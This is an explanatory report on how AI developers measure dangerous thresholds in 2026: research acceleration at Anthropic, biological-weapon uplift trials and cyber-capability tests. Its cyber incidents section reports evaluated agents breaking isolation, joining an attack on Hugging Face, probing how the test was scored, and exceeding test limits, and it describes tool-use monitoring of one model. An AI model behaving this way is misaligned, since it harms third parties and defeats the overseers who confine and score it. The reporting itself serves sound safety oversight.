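Companies also ask employees how much faster AI makes them. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times faster on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

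In a survey report from May, METR (2026) explained why AI tends to increase the speed of work more than its value. Suppose an engineer used to make two charts a day and now makes ten. The engineer is five times as fast at making charts, but if only the first two mattered, the other eight add little to the research. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI enables a valuable task that nobody could have attempted before. METR therefore asked about value, meaning how much AI multiplies an employee's contribution to progress, but conceded that people find this harder to judge.

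Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter reading of such claims. Under this reading, a fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would value AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as programming. The piece describes a gain of that size as very unlikely and says that, if it were real, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

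A single error can also distort the results of a small survey. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample, finer response options and other sources of evidence alongside the survey.

### Success on real research problems

A direct test is to give AI real research problems and check whether the results are good. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

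Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If the agents succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, for example, they would have done fewer than 30 alone, and a report that gave only the success rate would make them look more than twice as independent as they were. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the models had not become much better at this work even as their benchmark scores rose.

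Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected their work on both projects. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

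Measured by share of code, these two projects were entirely automated, yet they produced no research that the experts would accept. The agents could carry out the work but fell short on judgement, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected. But two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Anthropic has also released stronger models since.

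### The overall pace of progress

To measure its pace of progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Analysts plot these numbers against time and compare the slope before and after a given date. For example, if models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, the pace rose to 1.9 times what it had been.

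METR found that ratio in Anthropic's data, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in its latest year as in the two years before it.

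Estimates of the same company's pace differed through the second half of 2026, partly because they used different models.

| When (2026) | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August | Less than 2 times | Anthropic's public risk report |
| August | 1.97 times | METR's calculation from the private version of that report |
| September | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained doubling | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
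| By early November | 1.7 times | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 5 November | 1.9 times | METR, including unreleased models |

Anthropic's public statement in August was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed how close the company was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner says that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. So people with access to the same confidential data could not agree whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Two months later, the September card still reported no sustained doubling.

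The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from counting models that Anthropic had built but not released. As thezvi notes, someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. A regulator who relied on released models would therefore get a lower figure, and later.

METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole, because it covers tasks that software can easily check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks and accelerates the work further.

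### Why attribution is hard

Zinner explains how Anthropic's policy determines whether the doubling is attributable to AI. The company must compare its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

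More staff, more chips and better AI arrive together, and we can't observe how fast a company like Anthropic would have moved without the AI. Even if we could, the share of the speedup credited to AI would depend on the order in which we count the causes. Suppose a company's pace would be 1.3 times the old rate with more chips alone, 1.2 times with better AI alone, and 2 times with both, because AI agents need chips to run experiments. If we add the AI first, it contributes 0.2 of the total gain of 1, or 20 percent. If we add it last, it contributes 0.7, or 70 percent. Both answers are valid, so a company that wants to stay below a threshold can choose the lower one.

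After ruling out training compute, METR considered other explanations. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI produces about 80 percent of the current acceleration. At a pace of 1.9, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. This would fall short of a rule that required AI to account for the whole doubling, but it could satisfy Anthropic's rule, which requires only a substantial part.

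Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and increase the danger. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part of the measurement most open to dispute.

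Anthropic gave a more cautious account of 2025 in its August risk report. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused that year's speed-up, though it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. A developer could get better evidence by randomly assigning some projects to go without AI for a month. But such a trial would be expensive, and it would measure the speed of individual projects, while the threshold concerns the whole company.

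### What Anthropic told investors

In autumn 2026 Anthropic had to describe these uncertainties in a prospectus, the document in which a company offering shares to the public sets out its business and risks. It filed the first version on 26 October and amended it twice, and Zinner compared the three versions.

Anthropic first warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In an amendment on 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. At that point, it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

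Infobae also reports a warning in the November amendment that capabilities might advance faster than Anthropic can measure them, because the data it uses to judge its pace arrive late. The company also did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to keep people in charge of development.

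On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. It removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model, but kept the admission about the past. The day before, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the later report concerns the direction of the company's research. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, drawing on Gizmodo, likewise treats the change as a reassessment of risk that does not necessarily reflect a recent technical discovery.

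Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An amended risk paragraph is a strange place for a company to disclose that it had crossed one of its own most important safety thresholds.

The statement appears in a prospectus, which affects how much weight it deserves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi, who blogs at thezvi, reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, so faster research is also a selling point. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as even the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches concedes in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic also did not claim that AI could do the research alone. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor, though it may be able to soon.

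### Early warning and confirmation

The overall pace of progress can serve only as confirmation, because a change in it takes months to detect. In the earlier example, models gain either 10 or 19 points a year. If individual scores scatter by 2 points in either direction, the slow and fast trends are only 1.5 points apart after two months, too little to distinguish from chance. After a year they are 9 points apart. Anthropic's trend steepened around October 2025, and METR published its finding in November 2026. By then the company had finished training three unreleased models that scored higher than any the public had seen, and a red line that depended on this measure alone would not have stopped any of them.

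A company can rate its current work on the Automation Index every month without waiting for the next model, but the index was still late as a warning of acceleration. Claude led less than 1 percent of the research in February 2026, about four months after the pace had picked up, probably because AI can speed up much work as an assistant before it leads any of it. The index should do better as a warning of full automation, because tasks are likely to pass through AL4 on their way to AL5. An even better warning of full automation would be the share of real research tasks that agents complete without help and to a standard that experts accept. That share is hard to inflate with trivial code, and OpenAI already records how often people step in.

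Companies need to measure the value of AI assistance to get early warning of acceleration. They can do this through careful surveys or trials that withhold AI from some projects. The training-code task can supplement these, since testers can run it as soon as a model is trained. A jump in the score would be a reason to examine the model more closely, but a weak reason to stop using it. Code share can provide almost no further warning at Anthropic.

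The earliest signal is a forecast. Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on forecasts, since the threshold applies when it will "observe or expect" a doubling, and the 10 November determination rested on expectation. A company that waits for observed results makes its safety decision after the research is done. However, forecasts are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to examine. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and Zinner notes that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Developers could file their forecasts with an auditor, who could compare them with the results six months later and report whether the company tends to underestimate the acceleration.

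## Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons capability

Both the IDAIS red line on weapons and the Seoul ministerial statement left open how much help from an AI system is too much. Developers have since written more exact thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and declared some of them crossed. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon, so testers rely on indirect evidence from exam questions, expert opinion and harmless stand-in tasks.

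### A model's skill and the help it gives

A developer can set a threshold based on a model's own skill, for example the point where it answers virology questions as well as a specialist. It can also base the threshold on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than people without one. Skill is easier to measure because a tester needs only the model and a set of questions with known answers. Measuring uplift requires participants, a comparison group and often weeks of work.

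Measures of a model's skill and of the uplift it gives beginners can disagree. Suppose a beginner must get through both the planning and bench stages of a harmless laboratory project. A model with expert-level planning skill raises the chance of a sound plan to 90 percent but can't help at the bench, where beginners succeed 10 percent of the time. If beginners who only search the internet make a sound plan 20 percent of the time, the model raises overall success from 2 to 9 percent, an uplift of 4.5 times. If they already make one 80 percent of the time, the same model raises overall success from 8 to 9 percent, an uplift of only about 1.1 times.

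Beginners may fail to use a model's skill because they don't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong. But even a mediocre model can greatly help someone who knows nothing. A threshold based on uplift therefore has to specify who the users are and what they would have had without the model. A threshold based on the model's skill doesn't have to specify either, and it is the only kind that makes sense once a model can run laboratory equipment without a person.

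### The current definitions

The table compares five capability levels. Two are Anthropic's, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover chemical and biological weapons. The wording of CB-1 comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, and the wording of CB-2 comes from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The other three levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

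| Level | Whose ability matters | What becomes possible | Kind of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Uplift |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model, in place of world-leading specialists | Developing novel weapons from start to finish | Skill |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known threats | Uplift |
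| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model with equipment and no people | Experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the whole process for a novel or regulated one | Uplift or skill |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift |

None of these definitions includes a minimum size for the uplift. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but help need only be "meaningful" to count towards High.

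The baseline used to measure a model's effect matters almost as much as the size of the effect. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Suppose it instead compared each model with the previous one, and each of five successive models made novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed. Each increase would look small, but together they would multiply the original success rate by 3.7. A fixed baseline captures the total increase. Google DeepMind also uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what rival public models can already do, so the baseline for that decision can shift as those models improve.

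Google DeepMind also has a lower "tracked" level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. OpenAI's definitions may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite in August, but OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in late October (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

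Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls this a clarification, but Anthropic (2026) writes in its version history that the update revises the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The change shifts the focus from how much a model helps people towards how skilled the model is. The new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could halve the time an expert team needs without being able to replace anyone on it.

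### Knowledge tests

In 2025, much of the public concern was based on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. It adds that these tests cover facts and short tasks but not the manual skill and judgement people learn at the bench. A high score is evidence of a model's skill but only weak evidence of uplift, while a low score is more informative because a model that knows little can't teach much.

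A model's score on a knowledge test depends on how the developer counts refusals. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but looser limits on what it will answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 percent on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, against 63.3 percent for Astra. The gap probably comes mostly from refusals, because the weights are identical and Astra declined 29.2 percent of the questions, compared with 9.4 percent for GPT-Rosalind-6.

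OpenAI treats a score of 80 percent as a sign of High capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored just below that. To estimate the knowledge that safety training may hide, OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 85 percent. With this adjustment, the model exceeded the thresholds for High capability on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI classified it as High, one level below Critical.

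The newest tests measure more than knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, GPT-6.2 Astra worked through several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, designing the experiment and recovering from mistakes without human guidance. This result is relevant to OpenAI's Critical level, which partly concerns models that work without people. However, OpenAI has not yet set a score that would count as concerning, so the result can't show that a model has reached that level.

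### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous help from a model. This is closer to real misuse than an exam is, because the tester can follow up on a promising answer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to question a version that would not refuse. They used short, open prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. This is reassuring, but it is the judgement of only two people, and OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could help an attacker.

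Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Experts had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with the model's help. One task concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from the company's system card. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

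Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the experts worked about seven times as fast. This is a large speedup, but the estimate is a matter of opinion because no group did the task without the model. The exercise gave little evidence that the model can replace a world-leading specialist, whose judgement is the scarce resource. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording, which concerned help to teams with expert backing.

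thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic didn't say what result would have changed it. If 15 days is not enough, a reader can't tell whether 30 would be.

### The laboratory trial

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence because participants are assigned to the model at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that model parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters (classifiers) that normally screen requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

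The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The models could still have been useful, because the trial would usually have missed a doubling of the success rate. Five people succeeded without AI, so a doubling would have meant about 10 successes in the AI group on average, but the usual statistical test needed 13 to rule out luck. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a doubling.

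The result also does not exclude a meaningful effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the chance of some positive effect at about 85 percent. For completing the whole central sequence, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). So a modest benefit is likely, a very large one for novices using these AI models is unlikely, and no effect remains possible.

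The details help explain the gap between skill and uplift. AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It helped much less with assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that more time might have produced a clearer difference.

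The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the researchers warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. The more serious limitation is that the trial is out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 while it was running, and developers had released even newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. No comparable public trial of 2026 models seems to exist yet.

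### The developers' decisions, 2025 to 2026

Developers acted before any of this evidence was available. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, although gentic.news notes that Anthropic was not certain the model had crossed the threshold. These protections include filters on dangerous biology requests and tighter security for the model's weights. In July, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

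Anthropic's judgements about known weapons became firmer in 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, it found that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. gentic.news reports that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and that Anthropic put protections in place for both. In September, the company also concluded that Opus 5.5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to Webull's summary.

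gentic.news argues that this way of deciding leans towards "not crossed". If a company declares a threshold crossed only when the evidence is clear, and the best available trial can't detect a doubling, then it may never declare a crossing. The site proposes intermediate warning levels, at which a developer acts on partial evidence. Google DeepMind has something similar in its tracked level and in its "alert thresholds", which trigger closer assessment before a model reaches the main one. Anthropic's decision to protect against CB-2 risks anyway has much the same effect, but it depends on the company's discretion.

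A precautionary classification also achieves little if the safeguards are switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological classifiers did not cover the company's chats with contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

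### Precaution and its cost to research

One reason to act before there is proof is that proof is slow. If Anthropic had waited for the trial before protecting Opus 4, it would have waited nine months for an inconclusive result. Waiting for real-world evidence instead would mean waiting for an attack, and OpenAI warns in its framework that the worst kind of novel pathogen could kill millions. There are also people who would misuse the models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists whose use could support biological weapons development. The CB-1 and High thresholds concern beginners, so a trial with novices would not have measured how much the models could help these scientists.

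The objection to broad filters is that dangerous and useful biology often look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. It adds that sophisticated attackers can disguise their work as ordinary research. A filter broad enough to catch disguised work will also stop a lot of ordinary research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of innocent ones. It will block about a thousand innocent requests for each malicious one. Cutting those mistaken blocks by 85 percent would still leave about 150 for each malicious request blocked.

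Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had reduced biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model, by about 85 percent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, but *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that it still blocks most biology research tasks. An older model, Opus 5, answers the blocked requests instead, so researchers usually still get help, but of lower quality.

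Both companies also offer fuller access to vetted users. Anthropic runs a verification programme for life scientists. According to Infobae, OpenAI provides GPT-Rosalind-6 to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose, a credible use and control over who logs in. Such schemes largely answer the objection for drug companies and university laboratories, but they help researchers without an institution much less. They also make safety depend on the quality of the vetting, since the scientists Anthropic blocked might have had respectable credentials.

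How much research is worth giving up for safeguards depends on how likely an attack would be without them, and nobody can estimate that well. Google DeepMind describes its own estimates of harm as highly uncertain because it lacks historical and empirical data. If unrestricted access added a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and delaying one important drug could cause as many. If the added chance were one in 100, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and the safeguards would clearly be worth the delay. This uncertainty favours safeguards that a developer can loosen as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did with its filters, because it is much easier to allow a request that was previously blocked than to withdraw knowledge already given out.

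## Thresholds for offensive cyber capability

Testers can measure cyber capability more directly than biological capability, because they don't need a harmless stand-in. They can copy a widely used program onto an isolated computer and see whether a model breaks into it. After tests of this kind, OpenAI declared in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top cyber level in its policy. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The decision still took a lot of judgement, because the threshold depends on words like "many" and "hardened".

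### What the definitions cover

The policies use some terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system, such as a major web browser, has extra layers of protection.

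The wording of OpenAI's two levels dates from April 2025. The entries for Google DeepMind and Anthropic come from their 2025 policies.

| Policy | What the model can do | Part that people play |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Not specified |
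| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | None, or only setting a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Attackers use the model |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold, but the company undertook to study whether models could enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |

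OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer together than their names suggest. *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which OpenAI published in late 2025, describes High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A Critical model can develop such exploits against many well-defended systems without human involvement. A model that breaks into one hardened browser by itself meets the late 2025 description of High, and whether it also meets Critical depends on how many systems count as "many".

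*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it automated their work. For example, a model that lets one criminal do the work of twenty may not count as automation if the criminal still has to direct it. The critique considers such misuse relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw the model, because people would probably notice small attacks before large ones.

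Models moved through these levels quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and another OpenAI model scored 76 percent in November. In these exercises, a model must retrieve hidden text to show that it has broken into a system. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached Critical seven months later. By then it had retired its capture-the-flag test because the scores no longer distinguished between models.

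### The same skill for defenders and attackers

Suppose a hospital runs its patient records on a program with an undiscovered flaw. The hospital's engineer wants a model to find the flaw, confirm that an intruder could exploit it, and write a fix. A criminal wants only the first two steps. The engineer needs the confirmation because a scan may turn up hundreds of suspected flaws, and she has to decide which to fix first. So a model that is useless to the criminal would also be much less useful to her.

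OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the same underlying model at two levels of access. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, while the version in Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders, completed 92 percent. On exercises that imitate an attack to test a client's defences, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. A developer can therefore use a capability threshold to decide when it needs safeguards, but the safeguards themselves have to depend on the user's identity and purpose.

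Defenders can use these models too. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes civil servants using frontier models to examine the government's own software, much of which is public, so attackers can read it too. Giving defenders access first gives them a head start. If a software maker needs two weeks to write a fix and a hospital takes another month to install it, an attacker who gets the same model on the first day has six weeks to use the flaw. Restricting access for a few months could close much of that gap, provided the vetting works and no rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

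### How a simulated network range works

The most realistic routine test of cyber capability is the cyber range, a set of linked computers, often virtual, that imitates an organisation's network. Suppose a tester builds the network of a small company, with staff laptops, an email server and a customer database, and hides a piece of text in the database. She gives an AI agent access to one laptop and tells it to fetch the text. The agent has to work out what the network contains, gain further access several times and remember what it has learnt. Software checks whether the agent retrieved the right text, and the tester can count how many stages it finished before getting stuck.

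The instructions also specify where the agent may go. OpenAI describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents had to get through three connected simulated environments. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

Unlike short exercises, cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a long intrusion that could fail at any step. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert tasks on average, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Over that many steps, a small gain in reliability can greatly increase how often a model completes the attack. An agent that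 gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't retry would finish only 19 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish 72 percent.

Unlike a real organisation, a cyber range has nobody to notice the intruder and lock it out unless its designers simulate a security team. Completing a range is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out the steps of an attack in sequence, but weaker evidence that it could do so against a well-run bank.

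### What ten attempts can establish

In AISI's April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed them in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, although Digital Watch reports only 2 for GPT-5.5.

These counts are too small to show which model is better. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 percent for 6 in 10. The intervals overlap so much that the newer Mythos could easily be no better than the older one. If two equally good models had 9 successes between them in 20 attempts, 10 each, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37 percent of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per model to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. Such runs are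 long and expensive, so small samples are likely to remain common.

For a red line, the ranking may matter less than the fact that a model succeeded at all. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate were 7 percent, the bottom of its interval, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to apply a numerical threshold such as a ban above 50 percent, because 3 and 6 successes are each compatible with a true rate above or below 50 percent.

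AISI also tracks the time horizon of models, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months for METR's tasks at an 80 percent success rate, and the newest models were ahead of the trend on AISI's own cyber tasks. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they don't show that the pace has doubled.

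The rate of growth affects how often models should be tested. If a model can complete a one-hour task, its successor a year later would manage a task of just under three hours at the slower rate and more than seven hours at the faster one. A regulator that tested once a year could find that models had gone well past its threshold since the previous test.

### Incidents during cyber tests

Cyber tests have themselves caused harm. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cyber evaluation. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says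 that the safeguards the company used for released models at the time would probably have prevented the breach.

AISI had a smaller incident the same month. It reviewed 122 runs of a range exercise and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, in which agents had gone beyond the limits of the test. Seventeen cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

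Both incidents happened in testing, and neither involved a malicious user. OpenAI's Critical level addresses part of this risk by requiring safeguards during development.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, then unreleased. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, both in training and in use.

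Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, a substantial overhead for a safeguard.

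On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. OpenAI's strongest evidence came from laboratory experiments in which Astra attacked real, widely used software. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and could divide the job among up to 64 copies of itself.

- Against a hardened browser, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours.
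- Against a hardened operating system, it found several unknown vulnerabilities and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

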